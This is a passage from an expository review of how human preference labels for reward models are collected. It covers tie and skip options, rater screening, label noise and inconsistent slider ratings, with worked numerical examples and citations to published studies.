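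AI assistance weakens the incentive created by any payment for accuracy. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) points out that when an AI tool is highly reliable, extra human effort adds little to a worker's accuracy, and therefore to their pay. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of known-answer questions right, and a rater who checks its work carefully can reach 97%. In the 80-cent example, the checking would raise the average bonus from about 69 cents to 73, and few people would read two long replies for an extra 4 cents.

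Even a perfect payment rule would help only if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. It usually is for general knowledge, but Bennett warns that where higher confidence goes with lower accuracy, letting people choose which questions to answer could make the combined answer worse. This could happen in preference labelling. A fluent reply containing a false claim may convince the raters who know least about the subject, while those who half remember the facts hesitate and skip. The remaining labels would then favour the false reply more strongly than if everybody had answered.

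Weak preferences also may not be errors. On a factual question, a guess gives the organiser no information about the answer, so removing it loses little. But suppose 100 raters compare two replies. Forty clearly prefer A, 20 clearly prefer B, and the other 40 can hardly tell them apart and split evenly. If everyone answers, A wins by 60 to 40. If those 40 people skip, A wins by 40 to 20, or 67% to 33%, and the gap between the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula grows from about 0.41 to 0.69. The reward model would then greatly overstate the full group's preference for A. A single skip button would also record the 40 near-ties as if the raters had been unable to judge.

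## "Don't know" and tie options in data labelling

Shah and Zhou could pay workers to skip because all their questions had correct answers. Most labelling jobs have no such payment, and Eckman and colleagues note that many also have no "skip" or "don't know" option, so people have to pick a label even when they are unsure. Labellers rarely expressed doubt in the few studies that let them. Preference labelling is more complicated because a rater who doesn't choose between two answers may find them equally good, find both bad, or not know which is better.

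### A "don't know" button for tweets

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving labeling through social science insights*, tested how the design of a labelling task changes the labels. They had 1,007 people on Prolific sort 20 tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. Slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, show three layouts, each used with and without a "don't know" option. The first had all three labels on a single screen. In the second, participants answered a question about hate speech, then one about offensive language if they had said no. In the third, they answered the question about offensive language first, then the one about hate speech if they had said yes.

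Eckman and colleagues report that fewer than 3% chose "don't know" and that the overall distribution of labels did not change. They see this as an early sign that the option does not encourage satisficing in labelling.

The low rate does show that few people used the button to escape the work. About 500 people saw it on 20 tweets each, so they had roughly 10,000 chances to press it. If the 3% refers to labels, they pressed it fewer than 300 times, which is less than once per person on average. If it refers to people, only about 15 people pressed it.

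The unchanged distribution is weaker evidence, because there were too few "don't know" answers to change it much. If 40% of labels would have been "hate speech" without the button, and every "don't know" replaced one of those, the share would fall only to 37 out of 97, or 38.1%. Even in this extreme case, the drop of 1.9 points would barely exceed the margin of error for comparing the two groups, which is about 1.7 points. An unchanged distribution also does not show whether the individual labels became more accurate.

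A low average can also hide a few very difficult items. If all 300 "don't knows" fell on two of the 20 tweets, about 30% of people would have declined to label each of those two.

Krosnick's respondents chose "no opinion" more often as they tired, but this task was also short, since labelling 20 tweets takes minutes. And most people have some idea of what counts as offensive, but most would not know how to judge two long answers about tax law.

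Other factors mattered more. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) identifies two main influences on the labels: whether the questions shared a screen, and the labeller's first language. The slides also give some evidence that the order of the tweets mattered. People labelled the same group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder ones, but 33% after more hateful ones. So people who hardly ever say "don't know" can still give labels that depend on what they have just read.

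### Marking doubt without skipping

A labeller can also give an answer and mark it as doubtful. *CrossRE* (Bassignana and Plank, 2022) used this method to build a dataset for relation extraction, the task of identifying connections between the people, places and things named in a sentence, such as a footballer's role at his club. A hired linguist worked close to full time for about five months, choosing among 17 types of relation. She could tick a box when she was unsure, but still had to give a label.

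She ticked it for 447 of 18,608 relations, or 2.4%. The ticks clustered in natural science and artificial intelligence, where the text was more technical. Bassignana and Plank trained a model on each subject and scored it using F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when the model gives wrong labels or misses right ones.

| Subject | Relations | Marked uncertain | Model's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
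| News | 871 | 0.7% | 46 |
| Politics | 3,949 | 0.4% | 58 |
| Natural science | 3,088 | 4.1% | 40 |
| Music | 4,690 | 0.5% | 76 |
| Literature | 3,527 | 1.0% | 68 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2,483 | 9.6% | 45 |

The model scored lowest on the two subjects where labellers marked the most doubt, but it did nearly as badly on news, where they marked doubt only six times. The news sentences were mostly headlines or very short reports with few relations, so the model had little to learn from, which is a problem that labellers' doubts cannot reveal.

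Comparing relations within a subject gives better evidence. In artificial intelligence, the model scored 27 on the relations the linguist had marked and 47 on the rest. In natural science, the scores were 21 and 41. The politics and literature test sets showed no such gap, but each contained fewer than ten marked relations.

These gaps may arise because the marked relations are harder for people and models alike, or because the linguist labelled some of them wrongly and the model lost points when its answers differed from those labels. A scientist would have to review the marked labels to separate the two causes. The tick box shows which labels to review while keeping them in the data.

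### Skips on consumer complaints

In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave people a much longer job with a real opt-out. Ten workers from the freelancing site Upwork each sorted 3,000 complaints about financial companies into six categories, such as mortgages, student loans and debt collection, or entered 0 if they were unsure. The work took an estimated 20 to 25 hours and paid $120, but only to those who finished. Zeros counted towards the 3,000, so workers could skip complaints without losing pay.

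Workers skipped 7.9% of complaints on average. As in Bennett's experiments, flat pay did not lead to mass skipping, this time over several days' work.

Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026) reanalysed these skips in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, after removing one complaint that had no text. The ten workers each labelled between about 75% and 97% of the remaining 2,999 complaints. To measure difficulty, the researchers ranked the complaints by predictive entropy, using a classifier's predictions for complaints it had not been trained on. Predictive entropy is high when the classifier gives several categories similar probabilities and low when it is nearly certain of one.

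Workers skipped 2.8% of the time on the easiest tenth of complaints by this measure and 17.3% of the time on the hardest tenth, about a sixfold increase.

For example, in one complaint in the dataset, a borrower objected to a car-finance company phoning them at work. Three workers chose the official category, vehicle loans. Three chose debt collection, one chose student loans, and three skipped. The complaint was about both a vehicle loan and debt collection, so the skips point to a problem with the categories as much as with the workers.

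A skip is therefore evidence that the item is hard. The skip rate is 17.3% for the hardest tenth of complaints and 7.9% overall, so the hardest tenth accounts for about 22% of skips (0.1 × 17.3% ÷ 7.9%). The easiest tenth accounts for less than 4%. A skip is stronger evidence when it comes from a worker who rarely skips, so an organiser should compare each skip with that worker's usual rate.

Discarding skipped items loses this evidence and leaves fewer hard cases in the data. If each complaint went to only one worker, the developer would lose about 52 of the 300 hardest complaints and about 8 of the 300 easiest. With ten workers per complaint, nearly all complaints would keep some labels, but the hard ones would have fewer than the easy ones.

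The loss can be worse in active learning, where an algorithm selects which items to have labelled next. Many such algorithms select the items with the least certain model predictions, which people also tend to skip. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan simulated labellers who would answer 40% of all items but were much less likely to answer uncertain ones. Two methods that selected uncertain items got answers to only about 20% of their requests.

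Skips can also help an algorithm choose what to ask next, but the benefit was small in a test by Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan. Their method picks complaints partly for what a skip would reveal about the classifier, and they tested it using the workers' skips. After 600 extra requests, its error rate was 23.1%. A similar method, which allowed for the chance of a skip but placed no value on the skip itself when choosing complaints, had an error rate of 23.2%, and choosing at random gave 24.7%. All three methods used the skips when fitting the classifier, so the comparison does not measure how much the skips helped there. The test also used the official categories instead of workers' labels, so it did not include workers' mistakes. Most organisers would probably benefit more from sending skipped items to a more expert rater.

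Workers also leave many difficult items unskipped. Totakura and colleagues gave other workers film plots to sort by genre. They chose the right genre only 56.5% of the time but skipped just 3% of the plots. Perhaps they were less careful, or perhaps genre feels like something anyone can judge, so they did not notice when they were wrong. On a third set, of news articles, all ten workers gave the wrong category to 89 of 3,000 items. One was about currency traders' views of the dollar. Nine workers filed it under business and one under sports, but the official answer was world news. Business is arguably the better label, and a "don't know" option could not have revealed the disagreement because none of the nine was in doubt.

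### "Equally good", "both bad" and "cannot judge"

A worker who enters 0 for a complaint doesn't know which category fits. When a preference rater declines to choose, there are three possible meanings, and each has a different use in training:

- "Equally good" is a judgement about the gap between two answers. The reward model should give them similar scores.
- "Both bad" is a judgement about their level. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap, a reward model trained with it cannot learn that both scores should be low. The developer can still use it to find prompts that need better answers.
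- "Cannot judge" is no judgement of the answers at all. The pair should go to somebody else.

OpenAI's labelling screen for InstructGPT, the model described in its 2022 paper, kept these meanings fairly separate. Eckman and colleagues describe it as an exception among labelling tasks because raters did not always have to give a label. The screen had a skip button, and OpenAI encouraged raters to tie answers of similar quality. Raters also scored each answer from 1 to 7, so they could record that two tied answers were both poor.

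Other developers combine or omit some of the options. Raters for Meta's Llama 2 always had to choose an answer and then say how much better it was (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The weakest rating was "negligibly better/unsure", which combines a near-tie with doubt. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, unpaid visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote for either answer, for a tie, or for both being bad (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

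| Interface | Equally good | Both bad | Cannot judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| InstructGPT | Tied ranks | Low scores for both | Skip button |
| Llama 2 | Mixed with "unsure" | For safety only | Mixed with "negligibly better" |
| Chatbot Arena | Yes | Yes | No |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | No | "Neither valid" | Skip |

Wang and colleagues left "equally good" out of HelpSteer2-Preference to discourage fence-sitting. Their argument is much like Krosnick's about "no opinion", since a tired rater can press "tie" without reading either answer. But without a tie option, raters who see no difference must pick a side, and the reward model is trained on their choices as if they were real preferences.

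### A formula for ties

The Bradley-Terry formula has no place for a tie. Davidson (1970), in *On Extending the Bradley-Terry Model to Accommodate Ties in Paired Comparison Experiments*, added one. Each answer has a strength s, which in a reward model is the exponential of its score, so s = exp(r). The three probabilities are

P(A wins) = s_A / D

P(B wins) = s_B / D

P(tie) = ν√(s_A × s_B) / D

where D = s_A + s_B + ν√(s_A × s_B), so that they add up to one. The tie parameter, ν, sets how common ties are. If it is zero, the formula turns back into Bradley-Terry.

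Suppose A has strength 4, B has strength 1, and ν is 1. The square root of 4 × 1 is 2, so D is 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. The probability is 4/7 that A wins, 1/7 that B wins, and 2/7 that the raters call a tie. With the same ν, two equally strong answers would tie a third of the time, and answers with strengths of 100 and 1 about 9% of the time.

Suppose 70 raters compare A and B, and the results match these probabilities exactly, so 40 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 20 call it a tie. A developer can drop the ties, count each one as half a win for A and half a win for B, or model them. The table includes a second model of ties, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967. In their model, a rater calls a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold.

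| Treatment of the 20 ties | Gap between the scores | Implied chance of choosing A if raters had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.39 | 80% |
| Split them | 0.92 | 71% |
| Model them with Davidson's formula | 1.39 | 80% |
| Model them with Rao and Kupper's formula | 1.04 | 74% |

Dropping the ties gives the same gap as Davidson's formula because, in his model, a tie option takes votes from A and B in proportion to their strengths. The raters who still choose prefer A by 4 to 1, just as the whole group would if forced to choose. In Rao and Kupper's model, the threshold removes a larger share of B's votes than of A's, so the remaining raters favour A more strongly than the whole group would. Whether dropping ties exaggerates preferences therefore depends on how raters decide to call a tie, and we can't tell that from the 70 votes because they fit both models perfectly.

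Dropping ties can also remove pairs from the data altogether, because developers often collect only one or a few labels per pair. The reward model then gets less training to give equally good answers similar scores. Splitting ties or modelling them keeps the pair in the data and pulls the two scores together.

However, dropping ties protects the data against lazy ties. If another 30 raters press "tie" on the same pair without reading, dropping ties still gives a gap of 1.39, but splitting them now gives 65 to 35, which shrinks the gap from 0.92 to 0.62. If this were the only pair, raising ν in Davidson's formula could account for the extra ties. But a developer would normally use one value of ν for the whole dataset, so lazy ties on some pairs would distort the scores on others.

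### Training with and without ties

OpenAI encouraged InstructGPT's raters to record ties, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had earlier split each tie evenly between the two options. Neither paper compared these approaches, but more recent work has.

Jinsong Liu, Dongdong Ge and Ruihao Zhu (2024) used Rao and Kupper's formula in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* to prove that ignoring ties can bias the measured strength of a preference, as in the difference between 1.39 and 1.04 in the table. A model they trained with the tie formula also did better than one trained with ordinary Bradley-Terry. The proof holds only if people call ties in the way the formula assumes. Other language models supplied the labels for the training experiment, so the experiment does not show how far a developer can trust ties from tired people.

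In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested both tie formulas in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the model worse at translation and summarisation, but adding them to the versions with a tie formula did not. The results suggest that forcing a winner onto tied pairs does harm and that discarding the pairs wastes some information.

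*RewardBench 2*, a 2025 benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, can test whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike. It includes questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than blue. A developer could train one reward model with ties and one without, then compare them on these questions. The benchmark by itself does not show which treatment of ties is best.

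### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have randomly given some preference raters an opt-out or a tie button and others neither. The closest is the study by Beck and colleagues, which varied a "don't know" option, but for labels on tweets. Each developer in the table used one design for all its raters, so differences between the datasets could come from the raters, the prompts or the models as easily as from the buttons.

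In the example with 70 raters, such an experiment would have a second group compare the same two answers without a tie button. If about 80% of them chose A, as Davidson's formula predicts, developers could drop ties without exaggerating preferences. If 71% did, the raters who would have called a tie were splitting evenly when they had to choose, and counting each tie as half a win would match their choices. Distinguishing between those two results on a pair like this one would take several hundred raters per group. Distinguishing 71% from Rao and Kupper's 74% would take several thousand, or a smaller number of raters judging many pairs each.

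## How language-model developers have screened preference raters

To decide whose labels to trust, several well-known projects compared raters' choices with someone else's, usually the researchers', and kept the raters who agreed. This screens out people who click without reading, but it can also exclude people who read carefully and disagree.

### Hidden benchmark items in 2019

OpenAI screened raters with known-answer questions in an early project. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to continue stories cheerfully and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters supplied by Scale AI read four texts at a time and chose the best one.

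Scale AI first taught the task to a small group of trusted raters, who labelled a large number of items. The company kept the items on which several of them agreed as benchmarks, mixed these into the work of freelance raters, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. At first the freelancers could not tell which items were benchmarks, but during training they became able to, as the model's new texts began to look different from the older benchmark texts.

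Two researchers from Ziegler and colleagues' team later labelled 100 items that five raters had each labelled. The table shows how often two people chose the same text.

| Who made the choices | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A rater and a researcher | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

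Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, so perfect agreement was not a realistic standard for raters. The raters' agreement with the researchers was about halfway between chance and the researchers' agreement with each other on continuations, and about a third of the way on summaries. The researchers concluded that the raters' labels contained a lot of useful information but were not as good as their own.

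The choice of benchmark items may be part of the reason. Items on which several trusted raters agree are mostly clear cases, and a rater can do well on those while choosing carelessly in close cases. Timing was also a problem because the project collected labels while the model was training, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor rater's labels before Scale AI identified that rater.

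Raters also seem to have shared a shortcut. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying, a quick way to make sure that a summary is accurate. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. Copying did help with accuracy. The researchers found no false statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries. But raters even preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary, which suggests that they were judging something other than how well the text summarised. Benchmark items cannot detect a shortcut like this if the trusted raters use it too.

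In an earlier version of the task, people rated texts from 1 to 10, which made poor raters harder to spot. If most texts deserve a 7 or an 8, someone who always answers 7 looks reliable.

### Entry tests in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI tested applicants before they labelled any data for InstructGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers and wrote answers to sensitive prompts for the researchers to grade. They also rated their own ability to recognise sensitive speech about different groups. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports a "soft" cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers. The final team had about 40 labellers.

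For comparison, OpenAI hired other raters from the same vendors without testing them. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, these raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the raters who had passed the test. There is therefore no sign that the test made raters more consistent with one another. The figures don't show that it made agreement worse either, because the two groups did different jobs and may have compared answers of different difficulty.

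For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had raters converse with a model and choose between its replies. Researchers spot-checked the conversations and favoured raters whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They guessed that these raters would also be better judges of the replies, and writing was easier to check than labels. According to Coyne, Anthropic banned only a small number of raters for very poor work. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more heavily filtered dataset. Anthropic did not select raters by their agreement with researchers, so it had no pass mark to compare with OpenAI's 75%.

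Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) screened raters for *AlpacaFarm* with a short qualification round on Mechanical Turk. Five of the researchers labelled a shared set of answer pairs and picked 25 on which most of them agreed, although the instructions to workers mention 24. Of the 34 workers who took the test, the researchers hired the 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, as random clicking would.

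On 25 questions, a cutoff just above 70% means at least 18 matching answers. If every question is equally hard, the chances of passing are as follows:

| Rater's true rate of agreement with the researchers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (random clicking) | 2% |
| 65% | 31% |
| 80% | 89% |

Nearly everyone who clicks at random fails a test of this length, but almost a third of raters whose true rate is below the pass mark get through. The test also cannot show whether raters stay careful once they have the job. In the finished data, a rater agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time. This is below the pass mark, probably because the qualification pairs were clearer than the rest.

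### Selecting for care or for a viewpoint

Some projects have checked raters' agreement with the researchers throughout the work. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for training models to avoid harmful answers, required 90% agreement on a sample from each batch before accepting the batch. At first the researchers and raters disagreed about how an assistant should handle topics such as gun control and legalising marijuana, and about whether an answer had to be correct to count as harmless. Over two months of frequent discussion, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

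Some of that rise came because the researchers improved their criteria, which had been too simple at first. But agreement would also rise if raters learned to predict the researchers' views on gun control instead of applying their own. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which also required 90% agreement, warns that aiming for complete agreement could add the research team's biases to the data.

A single score cannot separate care from viewpoint. Imagine an entry test with ten clear comparisons and ten contested ones, scored by agreement with the researchers:

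| Rater | Clear pairs | Contested pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the researchers' views | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Careful, has different views | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a cutoff of 75%, the developer would typically reject the careful dissenter along with the random clicker. Scoring only the clear pairs would keep both careful raters. The developer could still use the contested pairs to measure how much raters disagree, without basing hiring decisions on those answers.

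Whether excluding dissenting raters matters depends on what the labels are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to decide, supply independent evidence, or decide with some authority of their own as representatives of the public. OpenAI openly chose the first for InstructGPT, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences", and selecting raters who agree with the researchers makes sense for that purpose. But if the labels are supposed to show what a community finds offensive, removing people who disagree with the researchers defeats the purpose. Coyne also warns that a developer could select raters this way, present the results as independent judgements, and so appear less responsible for the model's behaviour than it is.

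Screening raters for InstructGPT does not seem to have produced a model that appealed only to people who had passed the test. Untested raters preferred its answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as tested raters did. In another experiment, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. These results are reassuring about everyday requests, but the untested raters came from the same vendors, and an average over mostly ordinary prompts could hide large differences on a few political ones.

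### Raters who can look things up

Careful raters can also all make the same mistake because none of them has the facts. Anthropic told its raters that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The raters often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A rater could read such a reply carefully, pass any attention check and still choose it, because only clicking the link would reveal the problem.

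Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured the effect of letting raters check answers. They had the same people label three similar sets of answer pairs, each under different conditions. They then used each set to improve an existing reward model and averaged the resulting model's scores on standard tests.

| What the raters had to work with | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
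| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and rules for checking | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Under the full rules, raters had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code to see whether it worked. They could ask language models for help but had to make the final decision themselves.

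The same people worked under all three conditions, so better selection of raters cannot explain the gain. Closer reading probably doesn't explain most of it either, because raters who don't know a date can't tell which of two answers has it right by reading more carefully, but they can look it up with a search engine. This suggests that a lack of information had limited the quality of the labels at least as much as a lack of attention.

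Other explanations are possible. Rules that force people to check things also make them slow down and concentrate. The raters may have relied on the language models' opinions as well as their facts, although filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points in a related test. The three sets of pairs also differed, and reward models trained on them before the new labelling scored up to 0.6 points apart. That difference could account for the gain of 0.4 points, but not for the 2.1 points between the last two rows. The experiment also covered only the first of eight rounds of labelling. Giving another group the same time without the tools would help separate the effects of information and effort.

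Raters have less need to skip a comparison when a tool can supply the knowledge they lack. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's raters to skip comparisons they lacked the expertise to judge, but some raters used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak.

### How careless labels change the scores

In the earlier example, answering 30% of items at random reduced the gap between the reward model's scores for answer A and its rival from 1.39 to 0.90. Larger gaps shrink by more:

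| Attentive raters who prefer A | Share with 30% random answers | Gap without random answers | Gap with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 81.5% | 2.94 | 1.48 |

A can get at most 85% of the choices, however bad the other answer is, so the gap can be at most about 1.73. A reward model trained on these labels would therefore underestimate the difference between a small flaw and a disastrous one.

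Random ratings shrink the gaps between answers' scores without changing which answer is ahead. With a limited number of labels, chance errors in the scores are then larger relative to the real gaps. Training makes this worse because it pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model has overrated. Smaller gaps also count for less against the penalty for moving away from the starting model, though a developer can adjust the penalty.

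### Training on deliberately wrong labels

Dubois and colleagues tested the effect of labelling errors using simulated raters, which were OpenAI language models with 13 different sets of instructions. They reversed 25% of the labels, which has the same effect as answering half the items at random, then trained a reward model and used it to pick the best of many answers. Picking from more answers improved the results at first, but beyond a certain point the chosen answers got worse. The researchers call this over-optimisation, and they saw the same pattern in models trained on human labels.

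Without reversed labels, picking from more answers kept helping. The researchers also tried reversing 17.5% and 35% of labels, and 25% was the lowest rate at which they saw the decline. Varying the simulated raters' instructions mattered much less than reversing labels.

They also asked people to compare several trained models with an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. The starting model, which had no preference training, won 44% of these comparisons. Training on human labels raised this to 55%, and training on consistent labels from GPT-4 raised it to 50%. Training on the noisy simulated labels left it at 43%. Noise probably explains part of the seven-point gap between the noisy labels and GPT-4's consistent ones, but the noisy labels also came from a different mix of simulated raters. A single label from the noisy simulation differed from the majority of others 43% of the time, compared with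 35% for human raters.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, varied the noise more systematically. They treated a large reward model's judgements as the truth, made 5% to 50% of the labels wrong, and trained a smaller language model on them. They then measured how often the reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the starting model's, for summaries and conversations.

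When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50%, where the labels contain no information, it made the model worse.

These results give a rough idea of what screening could achieve. Suppose random clickers supply a fifth of the labels, and the other raters' labels are wrong 25% of the time. Total noise is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%, and removing the clickers lowers it to 25%. That would probably raise the win rate by less than five points, not counting the effect of having a fifth fewer labels. If the other raters are wrong 40% of the time, removing the clickers lowers the noise only from 42% to 40%. But in that range each point of noise lowers the win rate by two to three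 points, so the gain could be four to six points. This assumes that other models respond to noise as the small one in the experiment did.

Noise in real preference data can be high enough to matter. Gao and colleagues cite rates of 19% to 37% for disagreement between crowd workers' preferences and experts'. Some of those disagreements will be legitimate, and screening for attention would not remove them.

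Gao and colleagues also tried filtering the data, keeping only pairs with a clear winner. This worked well when the errors fell mostly on close pairs, as they do when raters are unsure. A strict filter helped even though it removed more than half the data. Filtering did not help when errors were spread evenly over all pairs, because they were just as common among the clear ones. Random clicking produces such errors, so a developer has to identify the careless raters instead. Filtering may also work less well in practice than it did in this study, since the researchers identified the clear pairs with the same reward model that defined the right answers.

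Checking labels also helped with existing preference datasets, where nobody had planted the errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their starting model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it. Reversing the labels that the checks had marked as wrong improved it further. However, language models had produced many of the original labels, so the result is better evidence about the value of checking than about careless people.

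Dubois and colleagues reversed labels at random, and the errors in Gao and colleagues' study did not consistently favour any style of answer. The raters in 2019, however, consistently rewarded copying, and the model learned to copy. In the AlpacaFarm data, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and using a reward model to choose the best of 16 answers roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. This does not prove a bias, because the longer answers may often have been better. A developer could measure the effect of such a bias by reversing labels only where the shorter answer had won, then comparing the resulting model with one trained on data with the same number of random reversals.

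## Inconsistent ratings from people who passed attention checks

People who pass attention checks may still change their answers when they judge the same thing again. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in two public datasets. They argue that inattention alone is unlikely to explain the inconsistencies they found, and that many of these ratings came from people who had no settled preference.

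### Two datasets of slider ratings

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. In many conversations, participants had to raise something controversial or important to them. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it. The highest-scoring model continued the conversation and gave two answers at each later turn, which the participant scored the same way.

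Participants had to be fluent in English, and Kirk and colleagues warned them that they would lose their pay if they used a chatbot to write their messages. Participants received no guidelines on what makes a good answer, because the dataset was meant to capture their own views.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans from Prolific score the same 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful answer would be. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was one about trafficking children. Most of the requests were deliberately borderline.

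PluriHarms raters also had to pass three attention checks hidden among the requests, each with an instruction to give a score within a certain range, such as 40 to 60. Someone moving the slider at random would land in that range about a fifth of the time and pass all three checks less than 1% of the time. Li and colleagues excluded the 8 of 108 people who failed any check. They also added three plainly harmful requests, which received an average score of 92.0, and three plainly harmless ones, which averaged 6.6.

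Neither dataset consists of ordinary preference labels. A slider score can change from day to day even if the rater would always pick the same answer from a pair.

### The same answer, scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where the same person had scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. They found 136, about a fifth of all the similar pairs. In 44 of them, the message, the answer and the model were identical. The two scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

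One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", a standard greeting with an offer of help. Ghafouri and colleagues classed this as a non-attitude because they could see no reason to like the reply more on one occasion than on another. They sorted the 44 cases into four groups:

| Classification | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | The reply to "Hello" |
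| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

A constructed preference depends on what the rater happens to notice, so a rater could reasonably see the reply about Kanye West as either balanced or evasive. If a rating is a measurement artifact, the rater probably misread the reply or misunderstood the task.

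The percentages describe only the 44 inconsistent cases. Ghafouri and colleagues did not classify the answers that people scored consistently, so the percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

### What the 44 cases can show

The classification depends heavily on the researchers' reading of each case. They coded the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether standards of judgement conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. They used these codes as a guide rather than a fixed formula. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, along with seven of the eight factual cases and none of the remaining 18.

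Ghafouri and colleagues cite this pattern as evidence against inattention, but it is mostly a result of their method, since they classed greetings as non-attitudes largely because they were greetings. The scores do little to distinguish the groups, because the average gaps in the three larger ones are all between 31 and 37 points. A person who has no opinion about a greeting and a person who drags the slider without looking could produce the same scores.

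The repeats were also accidental, because PRISM was not designed to show people the same answer twice. Language models rarely produce the same long answer word for word, but they often repeat short stock phrases. So greetings are probably much more common among the 44 cases than in the dataset as a whole.

Some of the repeated replies may have appeared together rather than on separate occasions. One participant thanked the model for its advice and gave ratings of 100 and 50 to two identical replies that mentioned tips on investing. The model probably produced the same text twice in one turn and both copies appeared on the screen together, since the participant is unlikely to have typed the same thanks in two conversations and received the same reply about investing each time.

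A person who sees two identical answers might move one slider up and ignore the other. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which is about what a slider left in the middle would record. This is only weak evidence, because people also like round numbers. But if the two copies were on the same screen, the scores don't show whether the person's opinion changed over time. The pair wouldn't skew a reward model either, because the model always gives identical answers to the same message the same score.

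Even when people gave the ratings on separate occasions, the other answers on the screen may have affected the score. The same greeting could be the best of four opening answers in one conversation and the worst in another.

### How much of the gap is slider noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points as their threshold because it was roughly one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores. If those changes followed a bell curve, about a third would exceed the threshold. A threshold set this way will flag many pairs in almost any dataset.

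Suppose a person's opinion never changes, but each score misses the intended position by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two scores for the same answer would differ by at least 15 points about 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points only about 3%. Gaps of 15 or 20 points could therefore be mostly noise, but gaps of 50 or 90 points need another explanation. This kind of noise is especially plausible in PRISM, where participants could not see the number they were giving.

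Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that sliders add noise and write that it may have been better to make participants rank the answers or to collect both ratings and rankings.

### Two wordings of one request

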